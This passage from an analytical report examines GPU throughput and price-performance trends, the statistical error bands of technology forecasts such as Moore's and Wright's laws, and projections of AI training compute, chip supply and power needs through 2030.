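Prices are the weakest data in the study. Nvidia doesn't usually publish a list price for its top GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own. The researchers had to approximate the B300's price from the price of an eight-GPU system.

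16-bit throughput grew 69 percent a year, but throughput per dollar grew about 38 percent a year for the best GPUs. Across the whole range it grew slightly faster, at 41 percent, because higher prices offset less of the gain for cheaper cards.

Electricity adds little to the cost of using a GPU. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 running at full power for five years, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, uses about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of its $30,000 price. The share is similar for newer GPUs. A B300 draws 1.9 kilowatts, which costs 19 cents an hour at the same electricity price, and SemiAnalysis puts the full cost of using one at $2.26 to $3.00 an hour, depending on the buyer.

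### Performance per dollar, weighted by sales

In 2023 Epoch AI estimated that 32-bit throughput per dollar on AI chips had doubled every 2.1 years, a gain of 39 percent a year. In an earlier study of 470 GPUs, it had found a doubling time of 2.46 years and concluded that anything below two years was implausible. Its newest estimate is 1.7 years, or 49 percent a year since 2023.

The new estimate measures something different. The older studies counted each model of chip once, however many people bought it. For the new one, Epoch AI divided all the performance sold in a quarter by all the money spent on it:

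performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

Each chip therefore counts in proportion to what buyers spent on it. The result is a good measure of what the average dollar bought, but it can rise just because buyers switch to better existing chips, even if none gets cheaper. Epoch uses one price for most chips throughout. Relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, the GB200 (Blackwell in its largest systems) scored 1.72 when it went on sale and 1.76 a year later, and the small rise comes from adjusting for inflation.

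Applying the formula to Epoch's published table gives an average of 0.92 in early 2023, 0.98 in mid-2024 and 2.3 at the end of 2025. Nearly all the growth came in the eighteen months when buyers moved to Blackwell. From the first point to the last, the average grew 40 percent a year. The fitted line gives 49 percent a year because a jump near the middle of a series makes the slope steeper, as the tensor core did for 16-bit throughput. Epoch's 90 percent interval runs from 36 to 66 percent, which includes the old rate, so these data don't show that progress has sped up.

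The choice of number format also affects the score. Epoch multiplies operations by bits, so a chip scores the same in both formats if it does four times as many operations in 4 bits as in 16. The GB300 does six times as many. For a developer who works in 16 bits, its score at the end of 2025 falls from 2.33 to about 1.6, below the GB200's. Using the 16-bit score for the last quarter lowers the average to 1.9 and the growth between the start and end of the period to about 31 percent a year.

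Some of the remaining growth has little to do with hardware. In 2024 about a tenth of the spending went on the H20, a weakened GPU that Nvidia designed for China under US export rules and that scored only about 0.3. Its sales had almost ended by late 2025, which raised the average. Google's TPU v6e scored nearly 6, but Epoch priced it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit. If Google sold the chip at a similar margin, its score would be lower.

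### Choosing a rate

The right growth rate depends on what is in short supply:

| Question | Measure | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| How fast will a fixed number of GPUs train a model? | 16-bit throughput | 1.4 since 2007; 1.9 since 2017 |
| How fast can a GPU generate text for a few users? | Memory bandwidth | 3.4; 2.7 for the best GPUs |
| How much computing can a site with fixed power do? | 16-bit throughput per watt | 1.6 since 2007; 2.9 since 2017 |
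| How much computing does a fixed budget buy? | Throughput per dollar | 2.0 by model; 1.7 by sales since 2023 |

Forecasts of training time also have to account for any change in the share of peak throughput that programs reach. The growth rates since 2017 are safer for forecasts because they exclude the effect of introducing tensor cores.

The cost of running a workload depends mostly on throughput per dollar, since electricity makes up less than a tenth of the cost of a GPU-hour. Energy efficiency matters more to an operator who can't get a larger power connection.

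At the sales-weighted rate of 49 percent a year, a fixed budget would buy about seven times as much computing after five years. Counting the GB300 at 16-bit precision lowers the rate to 31 percent, which would give about four times as much.

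## Why a fitted growth rate misleads

Even if a technology's underlying growth rate never changes, a forecaster can only estimate it from past data, and chance events will make future chips deviate from the trend. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) calculates how large these two errors should be and tests the result on the cost histories of 53 technologies. With five years of data, a ten-year forecast can easily be wrong by a factor of 25. Several of the worst forecasts in computing failed for other reasons, which no margin of error would have covered.

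### A trend with random shocks

Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. Farmer and Lafond assume that it changes each year by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

The shocks are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K. The same equation works for throughput, with a positive drift. If K is 0.3, then in about two years out of three the yearly change is within a factor of e^0.3, or 1.35, of the average.

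Ordinary regression assumes that a chip far above the trend line has no effect on its successors, which scatter around the same line as before. In a random walk, however, next year's growth starts from the new level, so shocks accumulate.

A forecaster with m yearly changes estimates the drift as their average:

estimated drift = (latest y − y from m years ago) / m

The estimated drift depends only on the first and last years' values, because the values in between cancel out. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τ times this drift to the latest value. The forecast can go wrong in two ways.

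The error in the estimated drift is the average of m independent shocks, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies this error by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ² and gives K²τ²/m.

**New shocks.** Each of the next τ years adds a shock with variance K², giving K²τ in total.

Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add up:

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

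The two errors are equally large when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover. At longer horizons, the error in the drift is larger.

If K = 0.3 and the forecast is ten years ahead, m = 5 gives a variance of 0.09 × (10 + 20) = 2.7 and a standard deviation of 1.64. A 95 percent band extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, or 3.22 on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of e^3.22 ≈ 25. With m = 50, the factor is about 8. Even unlimited data would only reduce it to 6.4, because future shocks would remain.

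Suppose the five years of data show a doubling every two years. The central forecast is then 32-fold growth in ten years, but the band runs from 1.3-fold, which is near-stagnation, to 800-fold, which is a doubling almost every year.

### Forecasts from five points

Five annual figures give only four yearly changes, which widens the band to a factor of 32. The forecaster must also estimate the standard deviation, K, from those four changes. Student's t distribution allows for the uncertainty in that estimate and raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.18. The band then widens to a factor of about 280 either way, so five annual figures barely constrain a forecast of the level a decade later.

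The accuracy of the estimated drift depends on how many years the points span. Moore's five points of 1965 spanned six years, which gives a factor of 21, assuming K was 0.3 and he knew it. His forecast for 1975 was only twice the actual number. Under the same assumptions, he had about a one-in-three chance of coming that close.

Adding more chips from the same years doesn't help much either. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted their 16-bit growth rate to 102 GPUs, and the 90 percent interval on the slope is only about ±5 percent. But if GPU throughput is a random walk with K = 0.3, 18 years of data give a 90 percent interval of ±1.645 × 0.3/√18 = ±0.12 on a slope of 0.48, or ±24 percent. The interval for the doubling time is then 1.2 to 1.9 years. Their narrow interval is correct only if throughput keeps returning to a fixed trend line.

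### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer, and kept the 53 with statistically significant improvement. They then used hindcasting, which means making forecasts as if from a past date. For each possible starting year, they used the previous five yearly changes to estimate the drift, forecast every later year in the record, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

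The errors grew with the forecasting horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The likely reason is that a good year tends to follow a good year. The fuller version of the model therefore carries part of each shock v over into the next year:

change in y = μ + v(this year) + θ · v(last year)

If K is still the standard deviation of the yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error becomes

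K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

Setting θ to zero recovers the simple formula. A value of 0.63 matched the hindcast errors well, while the tests firmly rejected zero. For K = 0.3 and a ten-year forecast, the 95 percent band is the following factor either way:

| Assumptions | m = 5 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent shocks, K known | 25 | 8 |
| Independent shocks, K estimated from the same data | 96 | 8 |
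| Linked shocks (θ = 0.63), K known | 66 | 15 |

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it fitted the forecast errors, so the good match is partly a result of that choice. However, this single value had to fit twenty forecasting horizons. Direct estimates of θ from the individual cost histories averaged only about 0.25, too low to explain the errors. The higher value may partly compensate for something the model leaves out, such as a drift that changes over time.

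Forecast errors fell as the window of past data lengthened from 4 to 16 years, about as much as the formula predicts for a constant drift. This is evidence against relying only on the last few years of data, at least for a typical technology.

K = 0.3 is reasonable for computer hardware. Farmer and Lafond estimated 0.24 for the cost of a transistor and 0.38 for DRAM. Most of the slowly improving technologies had much lower values. Across the set, K rose by about 0.76 for each unit of drift, so the technologies that improve fastest are also the hardest to forecast.

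The test probably made extrapolation look somewhat more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond selected the 53 technologies by looking at each full record, which removed nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which technologies to leave out. There was also some evidence that progress beyond about 11 years was slower than forecast, although few records were long enough to test this.

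### Errors the formula does not catch

The formula covers random shocks around a correctly identified trend. But *Trends in GPU price-performance* estimates that throughput per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, and also lists another estimate of 4.4 years. After ten years, forecasts from the two rates differ by a factor of more than three, even without shocks. Five mistakes can lead a forecaster to extend the wrong rate.

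A fitted growth rate can mislead by treating a one-off gain as part of a continuing trend. The clearest hardware example is the jump in 16-bit throughput when GPUs gained tensor cores in 2017. A fit that includes this jump gives a doubling time of 1.43 years, or 127-fold growth over ten years, while the 1.9-year doubling time since then gives 38-fold growth.

**A single fitted growth rate can combine several trends.** Transistor counts doubled every two years up to Nvidia's A100 partly because dies grew, and by 2020 dies had almost reached their size limit. Extending the two-year line from the A100 gives 434 billion transistors per die in 2026. Extending only the density trend, which doubled every 2.7 years, gives about 250 billion. Each of Rubin's main dies has at most 168 billion. Using the density trend alone would have removed more than half of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale.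 The rest of the error came from slower growth in density.

The arithmetic measured in Huang's law changes from 16-bit to 4-bit over eight years, so the length of the numbers halves every four years. Continuing that trend would require one-bit numbers in 2032 and half-bit numbers, which can't exist, in 2036.

**Picking record chips.** The fastest of fifty chips will usually be further above the average than the fastest of five, even if all of them come from the same distribution. A record can therefore rise just because companies release more chips. In the MIT data, the doubling time of 16-bit throughput is 1.32 years for each year's best GPU and 1.43 years for all GPUs. Using the shorter doubling time raises a ten-year forecast by half. Some of the difference may be real, since top GPUs can improve faster than cheap ones, but a forecast for a typical GPU should not use the rate for the best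 ones.

**Missing a physical limit outside the data.** Intel and the industry's roadmap made this mistake when they forecast clock speeds of 10 gigahertz and more. Growth towards a ceiling can look exponential until late. In the standard S-shaped curve, the logistic, the growth rate at level N is

g × (1 − N/ceiling)

When a quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it is still growing at 90 percent of its original rate. If it started out doubling every two years, a straight extrapolation from there would reach the ceiling in less than seven years. With K = 0.3, a forecaster would need almost 300 years of data to distinguish the original rate from the lower one. Forecasters therefore have to look for limits in the physics, because they can rarely detect them from the trend in time.

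Most of these mistakes don't increase K. The product of two steady trends looks as smooth as a single trend, so the calculated margin of error is narrow even when the forecaster has misunderstood the cause of the growth.

### Wright's law

One alternative is to forecast from production instead of time. In 1936, Theodore Wright found that the cost of building aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. In general,

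cost ∝ (cumulative production)^(−w)

Many economists attribute this relationship to learning by doing. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimate that w is 0.849 for transistors and 0.680 for DRAM. By these estimates, each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost of a transistor by 44 percent (1 − 2^−0.849) and that of DRAM by 38 percent.

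*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas by hindcasting the costs of 62 technologies. The formulas included Wright's law, a generalized version of Moore's law in which cost falls exponentially with time, and one based on annual production, which represents economies of scale. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Accuracy varied about a tenth as much between laws as between technologies, so a forecaster gains less from choosing the best law than from choosing a predictable technology.

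They also dropped one formula, which combined time and cumulative production, because it fitted past data well but forecast badly. When records are short, an extra parameter mostly helps the formula fit noise.

The two laws perform alike because production has usually grown exponentially too. If cumulative production grows as e^(rt), then

cost ∝ (e^(rt))^(−w) = e^(−wrt)

which is the generalized Moore's law with a rate of wr. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. For transistors, Lafond and colleagues give r = 0.582, so wr is 0.494. The measured rate at which costs fell was 0.498.

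Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies using the random-walk approach. They gave Wright's law the actual future production figures, which no real forecaster would have, and it still did only slightly better. Part of the reason is that adding up production over many years smooths out its ups and downs, so knowing cumulative production adds little to knowing the date. For DRAM, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.25 for production and 0.13 for cumulative production.

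The choice of law matters if production stops growing. If annual transistor output levels off after growing at the rate above, cumulative production rises only 6.8-fold over the next ten years, and Wright's law gives a fivefold fall in cost. The generalized Moore's law, which doesn't depend on production, gives a 145-fold fall. The hindcasts can't show which law is right, because few technologies in the databases had flat or falling production for long.

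Production may also not cause all of the fall in cost. Lower prices increase sales, so falling costs also raise production. Lafond and colleagues also cite Funk and Magee, who found technologies that improved substantially before companies had produced much of them. However, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) cites a study of the Second World War, when governments raised production for military reasons. That study indicated that higher demand lowered prices, but found that a simple time trend predicted about as well. The 2026 paper uses Moore's law for its main forecasts because Wright's law would require a scenario for future production.

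### A GPU forecast with ceilings

Another approach is to forecast the parts of a chip separately and give each part a limit. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 study by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, does this with data on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. It covers only 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary units, not tensor cores.

The study explains throughput by the number of cores (arithmetic units) and the process size in nanometres:

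log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 · log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 · log₁₀(process size)

This equation accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the logarithm of throughput. It also works fairly well on the H100, which came out after the data ended. Given the H100's 16,896 cores and a process that Nvidia labels 4N, the equation predicts about 52 trillion FLOP/s, while the actual figure is 67 trillion.

In the data, the number of cores doubled every 2.70 years and process size halved every 4.76 years. At these rates, the equation gives a doubling time of about 2.4 years for throughput, with four-fifths of the growth coming from extra cores. Epoch AI then added two upper limits.

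Epoch assumed that transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nm, close to the size of a silicon atom, and would probably stop shrinking between that size and 3 nm. The middle of its range is 1.5 nm. If process size starts at 5 nm in 2022 and halves every 4.76 years, it reaches 1.5 nm in about 2030, which is also Epoch's median date.

Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can add cores only by using fewer transistors for each. The lowest number in the data was 600,000 transistors per core, and the lowest among GPUs used for leading AI work was about 2.4 million. Epoch estimated that the limit probably lies between these values. In its projection, the best GPUs reach the limit in about 2033, and their performance then stops growing.

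To allow for uncertainty, Epoch ran the forecast 1,000 times with different limits and growth rates. Throughput levelled off between 2027 and 2035, at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Four years later, the forecast can be compared with Nvidia's newest GPUs:

| Forecast for the best GPUs | Record by 2026 |
|---|---|
| 32-bit throughput doubles every 2.69 years | Every 2.8 years from the P100 (2016) to Rubin (2026), but every 4.2 years since the H100 (2022) |
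| Growth stops between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Rubin reaches 1.3 × 10¹⁴ and growth continues |
| Growth stops between 2027 and 2035 | Too early to test |

The forecast has held so far, but it has not been tested severely. If throughput keeps doubling every 2.69 years, it will pass 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in about 2034. Growth since 2022 has been slower than forecast, and all of it came from adding a second die. Rubin reaches 130 trillion FLOP/s, or 65 trillion per main die, which is slightly less than the H100. Transistors kept shrinking, but Nvidia used most of the additional ones for other purposes, so this isn't the slowdown that Epoch described.

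The forecast was much less useful to AI developers because it excluded tensor cores. The H100 reached 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic in 2022, the year of the forecast, and the B200 reached 2,250 trillion in 2024, more than twice the top of Epoch's range. Epoch had stated the exclusion openly, so these figures don't count against its score.

Intel's projection, which the 2022 study cites, has a similar problem. Intel expected chips to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in about 2030. Nvidia passed that level six years early in 16-bit arithmetic, but its Rubin chip reaches about an eighth of it in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

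The limit on transistor size is the weakest part of the model. Epoch used process names as a stand-in for transistor size because the lengths in the names used to shrink along with the transistors. But the names no longer refer to physical lengths. imec's roadmap includes a 0.3 nm process by 2038, which would be smaller than a silicon atom if the name were taken literally. The model also leaves out three-dimensional designs, which can raise density by stacking transistors instead of shrinking them.

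The results also depend heavily on the fitted trends. When Epoch ran the model for the median GPU instead of the best ones, growth stopped at between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A typical GPU can't have a higher physical ceiling than the best one. Epoch explained that the median GPU had been improving faster, with a doubling time of 2.34 years, and trusted the forecast for the best GPUs more. Forecasters who include physical ceilings still have to choose the right growth rate. The advantage of this kind of model is that its assumptions are explicit, so others can see which one failed.

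### The case for simple extrapolation

Forecasters who predicted an early end to Moore's law have a poor record. In the late 1970s, many in the industry expected printing chips with light to stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and some companies developed expensive replacements, but manufacturers still print chips with light. In 2015, Scientific American's *Moore's Law Keeps Going, Defying Expectations* noted that many technologists had forecast the law's end over the years. Moore told an audience that year that he found fifty years of similar progress amazing.

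The magazine gives no dates for the failed predictions, so this is weak evidence of how early they were. But there is good reason to expect such predictions to come early, because a limit usually applies to one design, which engineers can change. Epoch AI cites a paper from 2000 that put the minimum practical thickness of a transistor's oxide insulator at 1.3 nm. Intel got round that limit in 2007 by adopting the kind of thicker insulator that Moore had described in 2003.

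Meanwhile, a line drawn from the 4004's 2,250 transistors in 1971, doubling every two years, stayed remarkably accurate:

| Chip | Year | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 80386 | 1985 | 288,000 | 275,000 |
| Intel Pentium 4 | 2000 | 52 million | 42 million |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 53 billion | 54 billion |

These chips are not a random sample, and others from the same years were far from the trend line. Even so, a random walk with K = 0.3 would typically have strayed from its trend by a factor of eight after 49 years. Transistor counts stayed much closer to their trend, which suggests that the industry caught up after a bad year instead of continuing from the lower level. Companies working to a shared schedule would behave this way.

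If setbacks are temporary, the random-walk formula overstates the uncertainty and a regression line is the better guide. Setbacks are temporary only if companies can catch up afterward. They could do so while they had several ways to add transistors, but a company that has reached a limit on die size can't recover the lost growth by making the die larger.

Simple rules also avoid some of the problems of expert judgment. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three. Experts may share the same information or have an interest in the result, and outsiders often can't check how experts reached their figures. Anyone can repeat an extrapolation and measure its past errors.

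Predicting the end of a trend too early can also produce a larger error than predicting it too late. In 2004, when journalists were declaring Moore's law dead, Intel's largest processor had 592 million transistors. A forecast that this number would never rise would have been too low by a factor of 92 in 2020, when the A100 had 54 billion, while a forecast that it would keep doubling every two years would have been too high by a factor of 2.8.

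## Projecting AI compute to 2030

The amount of computation that goes into training an AI model is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak throughput per chip × share of peak used × running time

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations. In March of that year, xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had 200,000 chips of the H100 generation. At 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, they would need 73 days for a run of this size:

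200,000 × (990 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 6.3 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10²⁶

Progress in GPUs supplies just one of the four factors. Companies decide how many chips to buy and how long to run them.

### Better chips and more chips

According to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Training compute for the largest language models has grown faster, about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six.

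Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, help explain the difference. They collected data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that the 16-bit performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year. Both the number of chips per system and the throughput per chip grew 1.6-fold a year. The performance of company-owned systems grew faster, at 3.0-fold a year, when measured in each system's fastest number format. The largest training runs also got 1.4 times longer each year. The product of these last two rates, 3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2, matches the annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI measured for 2018 to 2024.

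Over four years, growth of 2.5-fold a year multiplies the total by 39, and growth of fivefold a year multiplies it by 625. The table shows how much of each total is left after better chips have made their contribution:

| Doubling time of throughput per chip (years) | Growth per chip | Left over from 39× | Left over from 625× | Left over from 625× if runs also get 1.4 times longer each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
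| 2.3 (32-bit, ordinary units) | 3.3× | 12× | 187× | 49× |
| 2 (Moore's law) | 4× | 10× | 156× | 41× |
| 1.43 (16-bit since 2007) | 7× | 5.6× | 90× | 23× |
| 0.8 (Huang's law) | 32× | 1.2× | 20× | 5× |

If throughput per chip doubles every two years, better chips account for 38 percent of the 39-fold growth and 22 percent of the 625-fold growth, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Even if throughput grew at the rate of Huang's law, the 625-fold growth would require another factor of 20 from other sources.

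Developers can't get that factor by raising the share of peak throughput they use, which could rise at most 2.5-fold from 40 percent. Running time has a limit too. Pilz and colleagues calculate that the largest runs would last 16 months in 2030 if they kept getting longer at the same rate. A developer would do better to wait and start a shorter run with newer chips and methods. Once running times stop growing, fivefold growth in training compute requires fivefold growth in the computers' throughput.

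Better chips also arrive in bursts, and in some years they contribute nothing to the growth in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 400,000 datacenter GPUs in the third quarter of 2023 and 1.07 million a year later. That was 2.7 times as many GPUs, but their combined computing power rose only 2.4-fold. The average GPU was 9 percent slower because Nvidia had no new generation on sale yet and a quarter of the units were the weakened H20. Newer designs make computing power grow faster than shipments. Broadcom's shipments of the TPU chips it makes with Google rose 65 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, while the chips' total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI.

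### Forecasts from 2018 and 2020

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. They had about 15 data points. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) analyzed more than 120 models and found a doubling time of five to six months since 2010. Epoch AI currently estimates a doubling time of 5.2 months since 2020.

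Doubling every 3.4 months means 11.5-fold growth a year, compared with about fivefold for doubling every 5.2 months. OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017 after training it with roughly 1.6 × 10²³ operations. Extending the 3.4-month trend to Grok 4's release in July 2025 gives about 3 × 10³¹ operations, more than 50,000 times what Grok 4 took. Between the two models, compute actually doubled every eight months on average. AlphaGo Zero was far above the trend for its time, and GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute almost three years later. Part of the earlier growth also came from a one-time move from training on a couple of GPUs to training on large clusters.

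A forecaster using the 2022 study could also have erred in the other direction. The study separated the very large models that companies had trained since about 2015 and found that their compute doubled only every ten months. At that rate, compute grows 64-fold in five years, compared with about 3,000-fold at the rate since 2020. The researchers warned that they had too little data to be sure the large models followed a separate trend.

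Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) relied instead on a hardware price trend. She estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Her central assumption was that the computation a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years, or grow 32 percent a year. The sales-weighted rate since 2023 is 49 percent a year, and hers lies just below its 90 percent interval. Over five years, the difference produces an error of only 1.8-fold, and much of that disappears if the newest chips are counted at their 16-bit speed. Her assumption was slightly pessimistic, but it was far more accurate than the 3.4-month doubling.

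### What limits the number of chips

**Spending.** Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. Multiplying this 1.7-fold growth by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar gives about 2.5-fold, which matches the yearly growth in sales of computing power.

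Spending on the chips themselves has grown more slowly than that. In Epoch AI's sales data, it rose 1.6-fold, from $39 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $60 billion a year later. Performance per dollar rose 1.8-fold as buyers moved to Blackwell, so the computing power sold grew 2.8-fold. Without a new generation of chips, the same spending would have bought much less growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow or sell shares to spend more.

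The leading AI developers can increase their compute faster than the world does for a few years by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If the two companies start at 20 percent and keep growing a third faster than the world, they will have about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI calculates that for them to keep growing fourfold a year after that, the world's capital spending would have to more than double every year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending is now growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

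Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2030 and projected that a leading supercomputer would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power, about what nine nuclear reactors produce. They expected power to be the tightest limit, because no industrial site uses nearly that much.

The largest sites have so far grown faster than their trend. The extrapolation gives about 730,000 H100-equivalents for November 2026, but the Colossus 2 site has about 1.5 million. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and companies can build a gigawatt site in about two years. Developers can also spread one training run over several sites, as Google and OpenAI have reportedly done. Power therefore limits the size of one site more than the number of chips in the world, though it may still slow growth in the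 total. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple, and considers faster near-term growth less likely than before because of bottlenecks across the supply chain.

**Packaging and memory.** CoWoS is TSMC's process for joining processor dies and high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90 percent of its high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced processor wafers. Packaging and memory, rather than the supply of dies, therefore limited how many chips these companies could make.

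CoWoS packaging capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. The market for high-bandwidth memory grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Demand grew even faster, and by May 2026 hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year.

If the supply of packaging and memory keeps nearly doubling each year, processor dies will become the limit. Epoch AI puts AI chips' share of advanced processor wafers at 12 percent, so that share could grow at most about eightfold, even if phone and computer makers got nothing. Three yearly doublings would reach that limit. New factories would postpone this, but they depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which are slow to build. The energy consultancy Enverus estimates that AI chips took 20 to 25 percent of the world's EUV capacity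 in 2025 and will take about 30 percent by 2030. Its 2025 figure is higher than Epoch AI's because it measures machine use instead of counting wafers.

### Nvidia's chips after Rubin

In March 2025, Nvidia announced a chip called Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027 and a generation called Feynman for 2028. It gave no throughput for Feynman. It rated Rubin Ultra at 100,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, twice Rubin's top rating. Neither figure is a dense peak, but if Rubin Ultra is twice as fast as Rubin in every format, its dense 16-bit peak will be about 8,000 trillion FLOP/s:

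| GPU | Year | Full-size dies | Dense 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Peak per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 990 | 990 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2 | 2,250 | 1,125 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 (planned) | 4 | about 8,000 | about 2,000 |

From the H100 to Rubin Ultra, throughput per GPU doubles every 1.7 years, but throughput per die doubles only every 4.9 years. The difference matters because factories have a limited supply of dies and packaging area. A GPU with four dies is twice as fast as one with two, but a factory can make only half as many of them from the same silicon, so total compute stays the same. Forecasts that combine fast growth per chip with fast growth in the number of chips can count the same silicon twice.

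### Three cases for 2030

The cases below start from the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, so they sold about 13 million that year. If they sell 2.5 times as many in 2026, or about 33 million, the total will reach 53 million. OpenAI ran about 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At the same ratio, 53 million would need about 60 gigawatts.

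Colossus 2 has 2.8 percent of that stock. At 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, it could do about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. This estimate is based on the largest site's capacity because developers have published little about their recent training runs.

All three cases keep the share of peak at 40 percent and the largest run's share of the world's chips at 2.8 percent. They assume that no chips retire, that energy efficiency improves 34 percent a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues found for supercomputers, and that total capital spending rises in proportion to spending on chips.

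| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of throughput per chip (years) | 2.3 | 2 | 1.43 |
| Growth in throughput per chip, 2026–2030 | 3.3× | 4× | 7× |
| Growth in the number of chips sold per year | none | 3× | 5.6× |
| Growth in computing power sold per year | 3.3× | 12× | 39× |
| Doubling time of performance per dollar (years) | 2.5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Capital spending in 2030 | $1.1 trillion | $3 trillion | $8 trillion |
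| Chips installed by the end of 2030 (million H100-equivalents) | 350 | 840 | 2,200 |
| Power for those chips (gigawatts) | 120 | 290 | 750 |
| Length of the largest training run (days) | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Size of the largest training run (operations) | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 6 × 10²⁹ |

The low case assumes that investors keep paying for AI data centres but stop increasing the amount. It also assumes a modest 3.3-fold gain in the speed of the average AI chip sold between 2026 and 2030. The average chip sold in 2026 is probably about as fast as a B200, since Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by July, so the average chip of 2030 would be slightly slower than Rubin Ultra. But because Rubin Ultra has four dies, selling the same number of GPUs would still take about twice as much silicon.

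In the middle case, spending grows 32 percent a year, less than half the recent growth rate for the large cloud companies. The largest training run would use about 24 million H100-equivalents and 8 gigawatts of power, close to what Pilz and colleagues extrapolated for 2030.

In the high case, sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year for four more years. This would cost roughly 7 percent of today's world output each year by 2030 and require about 690 gigawatts of new chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, estimates that the world's EUV machines could make enough chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031 if they made nothing else. Growth at the current rate could easily last another year or two, but it is unlikely to last until 2030 unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth or chip efficiency improves much faster than it has.

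Training compute grows 1.6-fold a year in the low case, 2.4-fold in the middle case and 3.3-fold in the high case, so fivefold annual growth doesn't continue in any of them. To sustain that rate in the middle case, for 625-fold growth in total, a single training run would need more than half of the world's AI chips for 200 days. Even fourfold annual growth, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, would need almost a quarter of them.

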